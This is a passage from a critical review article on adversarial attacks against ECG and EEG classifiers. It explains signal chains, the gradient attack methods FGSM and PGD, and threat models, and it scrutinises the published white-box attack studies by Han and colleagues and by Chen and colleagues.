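# Adversarial attacks on medical signal classifiers: what white-box results show about deployed systems

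## How medical signal classifiers work and what an attacker may know or change

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's. Electrodes, usually on the skin, pick up both signals, which a machine stores as long lists of voltages. Doctors and technicians can read these recordings by eye, but there is far too much to read, so software does much of the reading. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, a review of attacks on systems that take bodily signals as input, that diagnosing seizures may need 24 hours of EEG, ECG monitoring in intensive care can last weeks, and millions of people wear devices that record an ECG. A classifier takes a stretch of signal and returns a label, such as "normal rhythm" or "atrial fibrillation" (AF, an irregular rhythm that starts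 in the heart's upper chambers and is associated with a higher risk of stroke).

Many of these classifiers are neural networks. Someone who can work out how a network's output depends on its input can often find a tiny change to the input that flips the label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates early versions of such attacks to 1988, their use against spam filters to 2004, and the gradient methods that now dominate to 2013. Researchers have since made them work on ECG and EEG. In most of these demonstrations, the attacker had full knowledge of a model that the researchers had trained or rebuilt themselves, and could freely edit the stored recording. How much such results imply about a watch or a hospital monitor in daily use depends on what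 happens to a signal before the classifier labels it, and on which of those steps an attacker can reach.

### From electrode to report

A single-lead ECG records one lead, the voltage between two places on the body. Watches and handheld recorders approximate lead I, the voltage between the two arms. AliveCor's KardiaMobile, a finger pad that works with a phone, is a good example because researchers have described its signal chain in some detail.

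The user rests fingers of both hands on the pad, and electronics in the pad amplify a voltage of roughly a millivolt. According to Li, White and colleagues (2019) in *The Current State of Mobile Phone Apps for Monitoring Heart Rate*, the pad then sends the signal to the phone as an audio tone at 19 kHz, near or above the limit of adult hearing, whose pitch shifts by 200 Hz for every millivolt. The phone's microphone picks up the tone, the phone digitises it at 44,100 samples a second, and the app turns it back into an ECG trace with 300 samples a second at 16 bits each. The stored trace covers a range of ±5 millivolts and keeps only frequencies between 0.5 and 40 Hz, according to *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Using 1D Convolutional Neural Network*. This filtering removes slow drift from breathing and movement at the low end, and mains hum and much of the noise from muscles at the high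 end.

The digital half of the chain varies more because each developer prepares the data differently. A trace must be resampled if the network was trained at a different sampling rate. *Multiscale Encoding of Electrocardiogram Signals with a Residual Network* describes a fairly typical sequence, which is to clip the signal, cut it into windows of fixed length and normalise it. Normalising usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so the network's input is no longer in millivolts. A perturbation of 0.1 in normalised units is 0.02 millivolts on a trace whose standard deviation is 0.2 millivolts, and 0.04 millivolts on one whose standard deviation is 0.4 millivolts. Cutting can also change the number of inputs. *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Using 1D Convolutional Neural Network* started with 8,528 recordings and had 10,151 after bringing them to a common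 length, so a success rate "per input" may not be a rate per recording, let alone per patient.

The network is often convolutional. A convolutional network slides short filters along the signal, passes the results through more layers of filters, computes a score for each class, and labels the signal with the highest-scoring class.

Research code tends to stop there, while products add further steps. Apple's ECG app for its watch is the best-documented case, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its reasons for allowing the app onto the market. Its *De Novo Summary (DEN180044)*, from 2018, lists three results for a 30-second recording: sinus rhythm (the normal one), atrial fibrillation (AF), and inconclusive. A recording can be inconclusive because the heart rate is too high or too low, the rhythm is some other arrhythmia, or the signal is too poor to read. According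 to the full text, which the consultancy Innolitics reposts, the app reports AF only between 50 and 120 beats a minute. The text also gives a sensitivity of 98.3% and a specificity of 99.6%, but these cover only recordings that the app could read and classify. Rejecting the other recordings helps the app reach this accuracy, and an attack on a network without this step does not have to get past it.

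The last step is supposed to be human review. The FDA's text advises that a medical professional review every notification before anyone makes a clinical decision. In a hospital, a clinician would normally see both the trace and the machine's label. At home, the user gets a label and a suggestion to talk to a doctor, and the user decides whether anyone with training looks at the trace.

EEG is processed in a similar way, but it has more channels and a much weaker signal. Wu and colleagues describe temporal filtering before the classifier, as in ECG, and also spatial filtering, which combines channels to bring out activity from one part of the brain. A disturbance at one electrode can therefore spread into several of the classifier's inputs or largely cancel out. In a brain-computer interface, the classifier's output is a command instead of a diagnosis. It might steer a wheelchair or pick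 a letter on a screen, and no clinician checks it first.

### Adversarial examples and two ways to compute them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer but a human reader's answer would stay the same. The perturbation is the signal the attacker added. NIST's glossary defines adversarial examples more loosely, as modified inputs that make a model misclassify or misbehave, regardless of how a human would read them.

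For medical signals, the definition of an adversarial example should keep the requirement that a human expert's reading stays the same. If the change turns a normal trace into one that a cardiologist would also call AF, the classifier has made no mistake and the attacker has forged an ECG. The requirement also means that a cardiologist who looks at a true adversarial example still reads the right rhythm and can overrule the classifier's label. It is harder to apply to EEG. Specialists do read EEG for seizures, but hardly anyone can tell from raw scalp traces whether a person was imagining a movement of the left hand or the right. The practical test there has to be whether the altered trace still looks like EEG, or just how small the change is.

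Two methods for computing perturbations recur throughout this literature. In what follows, $x$ is the recording as a list of samples, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that is small when the network gives the correct label with confidence and large when it does not. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small, whereas the attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to make the loss large. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows the attacker how to adjust $x$, because its entry for each sample is the rate at which the loss rises as that sample increases.

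The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It moves every sample by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

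If the total change moves a sample more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ puts it back at that limit. The method is called "descent" although the formula raises the classifier's loss, because the same step lowers the attacker's loss. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

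A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the signal have three samples, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 millivolts, a small bump. Let the classifier be linear, with the score

$$s = x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 + 0.5$$

and the rule that a score above zero means AF and anything else means normal. (No real AF detector is this crude.) The bump scores $0.1 - 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.5 = -0.1$, so the label is "normal", and suppose that this is correct.

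With the usual logistic loss, which for a normal signal is $L = \log(1 + e^{s})$, the gradient is the list of weights $(1, -2, 1)$ times $e^{s}/(1+e^{s})$. At $s = -0.1$ that factor is about 0.475, so the gradient is about $(0.475, -0.95, 0.475)$. FGSM keeps only the signs, so with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it raises the first and third samples by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05, which gives 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15. The new score is $0.15 - 0.70 + 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.1$, which changes the label to AF.

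PGD with $\alpha = 0.02$ raises the score from −0.1 to −0.02 after one step and to 0.06 after two, so the label flips when no sample has moved by more than 0.04. A linear classifier's gradient has the same signs for every input, so PGD reaches the same final signal as FGSM if it keeps taking steps. A neural network's gradient changes with the input, so repeated steps often produce a wrong label when a single step does not.

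The change works almost entirely because of its direction. Raising all three samples by 0.05 leaves the score at −0.1. There are eight ways to move each sample up or down by 0.05, and only the one that FGSM picked takes the score above zero. The gap between the gradient's pattern and a random one widens in longer signals. Thirty seconds at 300 samples a second is 9,000 samples. If a linear classifier had weights of equal size on all of them, the gradient's pattern would shift the score about 95 times (roughly the square root of 9,000) as far as a typical random pattern of the same height. A network can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail under a deliberate perturbation of the same size.

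The up, down, up pattern reverses at every sample. At 300 samples a second, that makes it a 150 Hz oscillation, but the KardiaMobile recordings keep nothing above 40 Hz. An attacker can easily add the oscillation by editing the stored file, but if the attacker applies it at the electrodes, filtering removes most of it before it reaches any classifier. The attacker can look for a smoother perturbation instead, but that is a tighter constraint, and the perturbation may have to be larger.

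### Five questions about an attacker

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can observe and can change. For medical signals, it helps to split this into five questions and answer each separately.

Wu and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which force a chosen label, from non-targeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. The type of error also matters clinically, because a missed case of AF and a false detection harm different people in different ways. An attacker might also be content to make the device constantly return "inconclusive", which most experiments would count as a failed attack even though it would make the device useless.

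An attacker may know the model's architecture and parameters, and perhaps its training data and preprocessing. The plain forms of FGSM and PGD need all the parameters to compute the gradient.

An attacker may get a score for each class, only the final label ("hard-label" access), or no feedback at all. Going by the FDA's list, Apple's app displays a rhythm category and an average heart rate but no probabilities. Anyone probing it through the watch would therefore have hard-label access, and each probe would require a 30-second recording.

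An attacker could change the signal at the electrode, on the link between sensor and phone, in the stored file, or in the array of numbers that goes into the network after normalisation. The closer to the body the change is made, the more filtering and resampling it goes through before it reaches the network. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) maps the possible entry points for brain-computer interfaces, from tampered chips in the supply chain to cloud servers. It reports that precise interference with a device's electronics, for example by an electromagnetic pulse, typically requires the attacker to be within about a metre.

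An attacker may be limited in how large the change can be and when it must be ready. Size can mean the largest change to any one sample, as with $\varepsilon$ above, or the total energy of the perturbation, and the two measures can rank the same attacks differently. An attacker who has the finished file has time to compute a perturbation for it. One who adds a perturbation to a live signal must prepare it in advance, without knowing exactly where the next heartbeat or window will start. In a later version of Apple's app, processing and classification begin once the recording session is complete, so an attacker who can edit the data at that point can use the whole recording, while one at the electrodes must choose the perturbation before the recording exists.

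The terms "white-box" and "black-box" cover only what an attacker knows and what feedback the attacker gets, not where, if anywhere, the attacker can alter the data. A hospital employee who has copied the classifier's parameters but can only view patients' recordings has white-box knowledge but can't change anything. An intruder who knows nothing about the classifier may still be able to overwrite recordings before the classifier processes them and see the resulting labels. The usual terms rank the intruder as the weaker attacker, even though only the intruder can do harm. Papers that report black-box attacks on ECG networks very often assume this sort of write access, which the term "black-box" does not indicate.

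NIST's taxonomy has room for most of this, spread over several headings.

| Question | Nearest entry in Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Goal | Attacker goals: integrity violation, availability breakdown, privacy compromise |
| Knowledge of the model | Attacker knowledge: white-, gray- and black-box |
| Feedback | The capability "query access" |
| Point of entry | The capability "testing data control", with no place in a signal chain |
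| Size and timing | No heading of its own; size and perceptibility appear as constraints on evasion attacks |

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. Four of them (control of the training data, its labels, the model and the source code) mostly concern attackers who interfere before or during training. The other two are query access and testing data control. Listing these two separately is useful for ECG and EEG because it distinguishes querying a model from changing somebody else's data.

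An attacker who needs no inside knowledge of a classifier may still need access to a patient's signal. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they require no inside knowledge and use interfaces that are open for normal use. This reasoning fits an online service where customers upload their own files. An ECG recorder's normal interface is a pair of electrodes attached to a patient, so the reasoning applies only if the patient is the attacker, as could happen with an insurance claim. Anyone else would have to find a way to interfere with the signal. Wu and colleagues also call the black-box case the most realistic, and their example is an attacker who buys a commercial brain-computer interface and tries to attack it. The attacker could experiment on that device but would not gain access to other owners' signals by buying it.

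The two works use the labels differently. Wu and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who has the architecture and all the parameters but not the training data, which they treat as irrelevant to that case. Vassilev and colleagues give nearly the same attacker as an example of gray-box, although their discussion of evasion attacks uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows only the architecture and parameters. Here "white-box" means that the attacker has the architecture, parameters and gradients. "Gray-box" has no agreed meaning, so it is safer to go by what each paper says its attacker had.

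### Four things that papers call the model

The original model is the network that its developers trained and whose accuracy they reported. Developers often never release it, so other researchers may build a reproduced model from the published description, usually with different data, and attack that instead. Their result shows a weakness only in the reproduced model. There are reasons to expect that the original would often share the weakness, but confirming this requires trying the attack on the original.

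A surrogate is a model that the attacker holds and uses in place of the target to compute the attack. Vassilev and colleagues call this a "substitute". A reproduction becomes a surrogate when someone takes the perturbation computed on it and applies it to another model. Vassilev and colleagues mention a successful example from outside medicine, in which researchers got past ProofPoint's commercial email protection by training their own model and using what they learned from it on the real system.

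The deployed system consists of the sensor, filters, classifier, rejection rules, surrounding software and any human review. It can resist an attack that fools its classifier. Suppose a perturbation makes a rhythm network classify a recording as AF when the patient's heart rate is 130 beats per minute. Under the rules in the FDA's summary, Apple's app would still return "inconclusive" because the rate is above 120, unless the perturbation also distorted the heartbeat count. An attacker may also get into the product through its passwords, updates or wireless links, without fooling the classifier or computing a gradient.

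### The PhysioNet 2017 recordings

Several of the main ECG experiments, including a white-box attack published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020, use one public dataset. It comes from a 2017 contest to detect AF from short single-lead ECGs, run by PhysioNet, a repository of medical recordings, and the conference Computing in Cardiology. *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the data on the contest's web page. AliveCor donated the recordings, which come from its own device, have 300 samples a second and were already band-pass filtered. The public part has 8,528 recordings, lasting from 9 seconds to about a minute. The organisers kept another 3,658 hidden for scoring, so researchers without access to those have had to take their test sets from the public part.

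Each recording belongs to one of four classes. The page lists 5,154 normal recordings, 771 with AF, 2,557 with some other rhythm and 46 too noisy to classify. A program that always answered "normal" would be right 60% of the time, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, would be 25%. The contest's early scoring formula allowed for this imbalance by averaging separate scores for the four classes. The organisers warned that they would probably change the formula, and the final score left out the noisy class.

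The labels also need care. A single expert made the original ones, and the organisers warned on the page that they were rescoring the recordings they trusted least. After the contest, Clifford, Liu and colleagues (2018) reported in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* a high degree of disagreement between experts on a significant fraction of the labels. At least one later labelling of the same 8,528 recordings has 279 noisy ones instead of 46, with the other three classes a little smaller. Two papers can therefore both use "the PhysioNet 2017 data" but have different labels for the same recordings. Disagreement between experts also complicates the definition of an adversarial example, which assumes that a human would read the perturbed trace the same way as the clean one. Where experts already disagree about the clean trace, researchers running a test with cardiologists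 have to measure how often they disagree without any attack before they can judge the effect of the perturbation.

Contest entries were open source by default, which helps to explain why networks for these data are easy to get and to attack with full knowledge. AliveCor gave recordings to the contest, but its own detector is separate software, which Li and colleagues describe as looking for missing P waves (the small bump before each beat) and irregular gaps between beats. An attack on a contest network trained with KardiaMobile recordings therefore does not test AliveCor's detector.

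## A white-box attack on an arrhythmia network that cardiologists could not see

Later work on ECG attacks often starts from an experiment that Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) described in a preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*. The team, from New York University, its hospital system NYU Langone and the company Evidation Health, published the work in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020. They had access to every parameter of the network they attacked and could change any sample of a stored recording. That much access makes it fairly easy to change the network's diagnosis, but it was harder to do so with a perturbation that a heart specialist would not notice.

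### The network

The attack targeted a 13-layer convolutional network from a children's hospital in Toronto. Goodfellow, Goodwin and colleagues (2018) described the network in *Towards Understanding ECG Rhythm Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks and Attention Mappings*. They built it to sort the PhysioNet 2017 recordings, excluding the noisy ones, into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and other rhythms. They mainly wanted to see which parts of a trace most influenced the label, so they took an existing 13-layer design and removed ten of the layers that shrink the signal. They filtered each recording to between 3 and 45 Hz, divided it by the median height of its R peaks (the tall spike in each heartbeat) and padded it with zeros to 60 seconds, or 18,000 samples.

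On 2,475 recordings held out of training, the network reached an accuracy of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.84, averaged over the three classes. For atrial fibrillation (AF), F1 combines precision, the share of the network's AF labels that are right, with recall, the share of AF recordings it finds.

Han and colleagues wrongly describe this network as the winner of the PhysioNet contest. It was a good academic network for its time, but nobody had compared it with the winners on equal terms. Goodfellow and colleagues aimed to match the top entries, whose F1 scores were 0.81 to 0.83, but they note that they never ran their network on the contest's hidden test set. They also chose the version that did best on the same 2,475 recordings, which probably raised its score a little.

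Han and colleagues attacked their own copy of this published architecture, which they trained on 90% of the 8,528 public recordings, with noise as a fourth class. They tested it on the other 10%, about 853 recordings, and got an accuracy of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.87 over the three rhythm classes.

### Why the usual attack leaves square waves

At each step, PGD moves a sample up or down by the same amount $\alpha$. Han and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and a limit of $\varepsilon = 10$, so a sample whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after ten steps and stays there. After twenty steps, a perturbation can consist largely of stretches at +10 and −10 with abrupt jumps between them. These jumps are hard to see in the texture of a photograph, but an ECG is a thin line with long, nearly flat stretches between beats, where they look like square steps that no heart produces.

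An attacker could compute the usual perturbation and smooth it afterwards, but smoothing may undo the attack. The up, down, up pattern that fools the toy classifier described earlier averages out to almost nothing. Han and colleagues instead put the smoothing inside the optimisation. They start from a rough perturbation $u$, average it with five bell-shaped (Gaussian) kernels, and add the result to the recording:

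$$x'(u) = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} u * K(s_i, \sigma_i)$$

The symbol $*$ stands for convolution, which here means replacing each sample of $u$ by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The kernel $K(s, \sigma)$ covers $s$ samples and gives a neighbour $k$ samples away a weight proportional to $e^{-k^2/2\sigma^2}$, with the weights scaled to add up to one. The five sizes are 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples, with $\sigma$ equal to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. PGD then runs on $u$ instead of on the recording:

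$$u_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(u_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_u L(\theta, x'(u_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

The clip keeps every sample of $u$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. The attack starts from the result of 20 ordinary PGD steps, then takes 40 more steps in this form.

Averaging over the five kernels turns a jump from −10 to +10 into a ramp with no step larger than about 3.3. A pattern that reverses at every sample keeps only about 4% of its height, while a plateau at least 19 samples long (63 milliseconds at this sampling rate) reaches its full height. The gradient is calculated through the averaging, so the search moves towards slow changes, which the averaging reduces less.

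Because the weights add up to one, the smoothed perturbation also stays within $\varepsilon$. Ordinary PGD could in principle have found the same perturbation, so smoothing just narrows the attacker's choice. This seems to weaken the attack only a little. Wiedeman and Wang (2022), in *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, ran both attacks on the PhysioNet data against an ensemble, a set of networks whose outputs they combined. The ensemble's accuracy fell from 83.8% on clean recordings to 10.9% under ordinary PGD and 16.2% under the smoothed attack, both at $\varepsilon = 50$.

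Han and colleagues do not give a unit for $\varepsilon = 10$. It can't be on the scale that Goodfellow and colleagues used, where a typical R peak has a height of 1, because a shift of 10 would hide the trace. The unit is more likely the integer unit of the stored files. Either way, they state no voltage to compare with the noise at a real electrode.

### The results, and what each one counts

| What was measured | Counted over | Result |
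|---|---|---|
| Network's label changed | Test recordings it had classified correctly | 74% |
| Clinicians saw the same class | 250 pairs of original and altered traces | 246.5 on average (98.6%) |
| Clinicians picked out the altered trace, ordinary PGD | 100 pairs | 95% |
| Clinicians picked out the altered trace, smoothed attack | 100 pairs | 62% |
| Attack still worked after added noise | Test recordings on which it had worked | 87.6% |

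The 74% counts only recordings that the network had classified correctly before the attack, so the remaining accuracy is about 0.88 × 0.26 = 0.23, or about 195 of the 853 recordings. This is approximate because the 0.88 covers the three rhythm classes, while the attack also covered noise. Labelling every recording "normal" would give an accuracy of about 60%.

The attack tried to get AF recordings labelled "normal", while for the other classes any wrong label counted as a success. The 74% figure combines all the classes. Because AF makes up only about 9% of the data, the attack could have hidden nearly every case of AF, or very few, and still produced that figure.

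The 98.6% figure comes from clinicians, who looked at 250 pairs of signals and judged that, on average, 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. It supports the claim that the perturbation did not change how clinicians read the signals. At one point, Han and colleagues incorrectly describe it as the share of signals created by their method that the model misdiagnosed. If those pairs are typical, the attack produced true adversarial examples for about 0.74 × 0.986, or 73%, of the correctly classified recordings.

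Only two clinicians took part, a board-certified medicine specialist and a specialist in cardiac electrophysiology (the heart's electrical activity). They judged whether two traces belonged to the same class, which is easier to agree on than a diagnosis of each trace alone. A stricter test would have cardiologists diagnose a mix of altered and clean traces one at a time.

"Could not see" is also a little too strong. The abstract of the journal version, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2020), calls the smoothed examples "invisible to human expert evaluation". Guessing would find the altered trace in 50% of pairs. The electrophysiologist found it in 65% and the other clinician in 59%. If each of them judged all 100 pairs, guessing would give a score between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, so the electrophysiologist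 was probably noticing something. However, both had the original for comparison, and a clinician in practice would not. The drop from 95% with the ordinary attack to 62% with the smoothed one is good evidence that smoothing hides most of what makes the ordinary attack noticeable.

Han and colleagues also checked whether their adversarial examples were isolated cases. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 5, smoothed the whole perturbation again and clipped it. They did this 1,000 times for one recording, and the network misclassified all 1,000 versions. They made some new signals by splicing the left part of one version to the right part of another, and others by drawing random values from the band that the 1,000 versions covered and smoothing the result. The network misclassified all of these too.

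This was a fairly gentle test, since the averaging shrinks noise of 5 to about 1.5, against a limit of 10. But the repeated smoothing also acts as a mild filter, and the attack mostly survived it, which is weak evidence that a smoothed perturbation might get through some of the filtering in a real recorder. The noise and splicing tests did not cover a perturbation that arrives early or late relative to the heartbeat, as it might in a live signal.

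### From "models" to "devices"

The journal article's title refers to "deep learning models", but a day after publication, Yirka (2020) wrote on the news site Medical Xpress, in *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack*, that the researchers had tested their attack on electrocardiogram devices.

Han and colleagues did not attack any company's product or algorithm. They mention the Apple Watch and an implantable Medtronic monitor only as examples of where single-lead ECGs are in use. Their recordings came from AliveCor's handheld recorder, but they worked from files that anyone can download, and they added the perturbation to the stored numbers rather than to the voltage at an electrode. The 74% figure counts any change of label across all classes, so Yirka is wrong to report it as the share of normal ECGs that the network mistook for AF.

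According to Yirka's article, the researchers acknowledge that a hacker would find it hard to repeat the attack on data from a real device, because that would take direct access, which is unlikely. This is a reporter's paraphrase, and the 2019 preprint contains no such caveat. In it, Han and colleagues warn that malicious actors could inject small perturbations into real-world data, and they list pacemakers, defibrillators, clinical trials and insurance claims as possible targets, though they tested none of these. Pacemakers normally sense the heart from inside the body, so results from a network trained on finger recordings are weak evidence about them.

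In the preprint, Han and colleagues propose that platforms certify that nobody has tampered with the data between the device and the analysis. In the journal abstract, they likewise urge care with ECGs "that may have been altered", especially where someone stands to gain from a wrong label. Certification would protect against edits to a stored recording but not against a disturbance that enters through the electrodes, because the device would record the disturbed signal and certify it as genuine.

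### What the worst case is worth

The experiment shows that for most of the recordings the network classified correctly, there is a nearby signal that a clinician would read the same way but the network gets wrong. Its accuracy of 0.88 on ordinary test data did not measure this weakness. The 74% is a minimum for that $\varepsilon$, since a better search might find failures among the remaining recordings.

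The noise tests started from signals that already fooled the network. They show that many signals close to an adversarial example also fool it, but not that ordinary noise would often cause the network to fail.

Wiedeman and Wang treat adversarial attacks as worst-case scenarios, and use them to check whether an ensemble can flag the recordings it is likely to get wrong, so that a human can read those. This is useful even if nobody ever attacks a hospital. Their undefended ensemble was 74.9% accurate at $\varepsilon = 10$ under the smoothed attack, but this figure is not comparable to the 0.23 that remains in Han and colleagues' experiment, because Wiedeman and Wang computed the attack on one network and scored the whole ensemble. When they trained the networks to rely on different features and different frequency bands, accuracy at $\varepsilon = 50$ rose from 16.2% to 57.8%.

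Lior Jankelson, the senior author of the *Nature Medicine* paper, emphasizes the scale of deployment. In an interview for Healio's *Safety, reliability crucial in AI development for ECG readings* (2020), he argues that developers should make sure their algorithms resist adversarial examples before deploying them unsupervised in millions of wearable recorders. Until then, he wants an expert to read every ECG taken for a medical purpose. Expert review should work well against this attack, but it doesn't help a user at home who reads "normal" and never shows the trace to anyone.

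Han and colleagues suggest that people resist these perturbations because they rely on coarse features, such as the gaps between beats and the shape of the P wave, which small changes barely affect. Goodfellow and colleagues' maps of their network's attention partly support this explanation. For normal rhythm, the maps did not highlight the P wave, which a cardiologist would look for, but for AF they were strongest in the longest gaps before a beat, where a missing P wave is easiest to see. Jankelson's proposal to combine networks with classifiers built on physiology follows from the same idea.

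Training on adversarial examples is the more common remedy. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) uses the attack's smoothing to generate such examples for a model that detects weak pumping in patients with congenital heart disease. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, tested the smoothed attack on a different network and a 12-lead dataset, and F1 fell from 0.796 to 0.532. After training on such attacks, it fell only to 0.712. Their reference list gives the wrong title for Han and colleagues' paper, which is a reason for some caution about the details. The 0.712 is also close to a best case, because the network was trained and tested on the same kind of attack. Han and colleagues had warned that such training protects only against methods the developers already know.

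## An attack on a reproduced model when the original was never released

Han and colleagues attacked their own copy of a published network, but the copy and the original had learned from the same public recordings. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) attacked a copy of a better-known network. The developers of the original had trained it on private recordings from a different kind of device. Chen, Huang and colleagues could make the copy output almost any label they wanted. They also simulated an attack on a heart signal while a device is recording it, which Han and colleagues had not tried.

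### The original and the copy

In *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Rajpurkar, Hannun and colleagues (2017) built a 34-layer network to recognise 12 kinds of arrhythmia as well as normal rhythm and noise. Their recordings came from the Zio Patch, a monitor that patients wear for up to 14 days. They tested the network on 336 recordings that committees of three cardiologists had labelled. Its F1 score for naming the rhythms in each recording was 0.809, while six cardiologists working alone averaged 0.751.

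According to Chen and colleagues, neither the dataset nor the trained model is public, but the developers published their training code. The instructions on ecosyste.ms' page *Cardiologist-level arrhythmia detection and classification in ambulatory electrocardiograms* show how to train a network on the PhysioNet 2017 recordings, but they don't mention trained parameters. Anyone can therefore build a network of the same design, but it will have different parameters.

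Andreotti, Carr and colleagues at Oxford had already built such a network for the PhysioNet contest, working from Rajpurkar and colleagues' description. In *Comparing Feature-Based Classifiers and Convolutional Neural Networks to Detect Arrhythmia*, they complain that Rajpurkar and colleagues gave too little detail about how they annotated and validated the data, and did not justify choices such as the number of layers. The Oxford team released its code and trained models, which gave Chen and colleagues everything they needed for a white-box attack.

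| | Original (Rajpurkar and colleagues) | Reproduction (Andreotti and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Zio Patch, worn for days | KardiaMobile, held for about 30 seconds |
| Sampling rate | 200 Hz | 300 Hz |
| Classes | 14: 12 arrhythmias, normal rhythm, noise | 4: normal, AF, other rhythm, noise |
| Output | One label about every 1.3 seconds | One label per recording |
| Data for training and validation | 64,121 recordings from 29,163 patients | 8,528 public recordings, plus 2,000 AF segments from other databases and 2,284 reversed or simulated noisy ones |
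| Preprocessing | A "robust normalization strategy", not described further | Mean 0 and variance 1, cut or padded to a fixed length |
| F1 | 0.809 per recording, 0.776 per label | 0.724 in cross-validation (30-second input); 0.79 in the contest (60-second input) |

The last row covers two versions of the reproduction. The contest limited entries to 50 megabytes, so Andreotti and colleagues cut the network from about 13.5 million parameters to 1.5 million. The smaller network took 60 seconds of signal and scored 0.83 on part of the hidden test set and 0.79 in the final ranking. Chen and colleagues do not say which version they attacked, but their inputs had 9,000 samples, or 30 seconds. The only 30-second version with all four classes that Andreotti and colleagues report results for keeps the original design. If Chen and colleagues attacked that version, their target was closer to the original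 than the contest entry was, but it has no score on the hidden test set.

### Editing a stored recording

In Chen and colleagues' Type I attack, the attacker edits a stored recording. Their example attackers are a cardiologist who wants to fool an insurer's checking software and a hacker who intercepts recordings on their way to a cloud service. All their attacks are targeted, meaning they aim for a specific wrong label, which is harder than getting any wrong label.

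PGD searches within a fixed limit for the change that raises the loss most. Chen and colleagues instead look for the least noticeable change that produces the target label $t$, by minimising

$$D(x, x') + c \cdot \max\Big(0,\ \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')\Big)$$

Here $D$ measures how different the altered recording $x'$ looks from the original $x$, and $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. The second term is positive while another class outscores the target and zero once the target has the top score, after which the search only has to reduce $D$. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term relative to $D$.

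For images, $D$ is often based on the $L_2$ norm, which adds up the squared changes to all the samples. On an ECG, this left a series of small peaks that a heart would almost never produce. People compare curves by their overall shape, and dynamic time warping, which stretches one curve in time to fit another, comes closer to how they judge similarity. But a version of it that works with gradients took 12.28 seconds of processor time per step, against 0.05 seconds for the $L_2$ norm. Chen and colleagues therefore devised a smoothness metric that is just as quick. With $\delta = x' - x$ for the perturbation, it is the variance of the differences between neighbouring samples:

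$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \mathrm{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1})$$

Suppose one perturbation alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 at every sample. The differences between its successive samples alternate between +0.2 and −0.2, so their variance is 0.04. Suppose another perturbation is a slow wave of the same height, with one cycle per second, sampled 300 times per second. It changes by at most about 0.002 between samples, and the variance of its differences is about 0.000002. The alternating pattern's squared $L_2$ norm is only twice that of the slow wave, but its value on the smoothness metric is about 18,000 times as high.

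A perturbation scores zero whenever its differences are all equal, so a straight ramp scores zero as well as a constant. Chen and colleagues say that only a constant does, which isn't quite right. A slow ramp does little harm to a trace, since electrodes drift anyway, but the example shows that the metric penalises jaggedness and hardly limits size. Chen and colleagues also tried a combined metric, which adds 0.01 times the squared $L_2$ norm.

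They attacked 360 recordings from each of the three rhythm classes and 220 noisy ones, aiming each at the three other labels in turn, for a total of 3,900 attacks per metric. Going by their percentages, 31 attacks failed with the $L_2$ norm, mostly when the target was "normal". One failed with the smoothness metric, and none failed with the combined metric.

These rates can't be fairly compared with the 74% that Han and colleagues reported for an easier goal, though they look much better. Han and colleagues capped the size of the perturbation, whereas Chen and colleagues set no cap in the Type I attack and do not report how large their perturbations were. An attacker who can change the signal enough can reach nearly any label.

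To test whether the changes are hard to notice, they first asked 57 online workers which of two altered traces looked more like the original. The workers chose the trace made with the smoothness metric over the one made with the $L_2$ norm in 81% of comparisons, and over the one made with the combined metric in about 60%.

They then showed three cardiologists 48 traces in random order: 12 originals and three altered versions of each, one per metric. The cardiologists labelled every trace separately, which is a stricter test than the pairs Han and colleagues used. All three gave every altered trace the same label as its original. But with only twelve recordings, a perturbation that changed a cardiologist's reading one time in five would still leave all twelve readings unchanged about 7% of the time.

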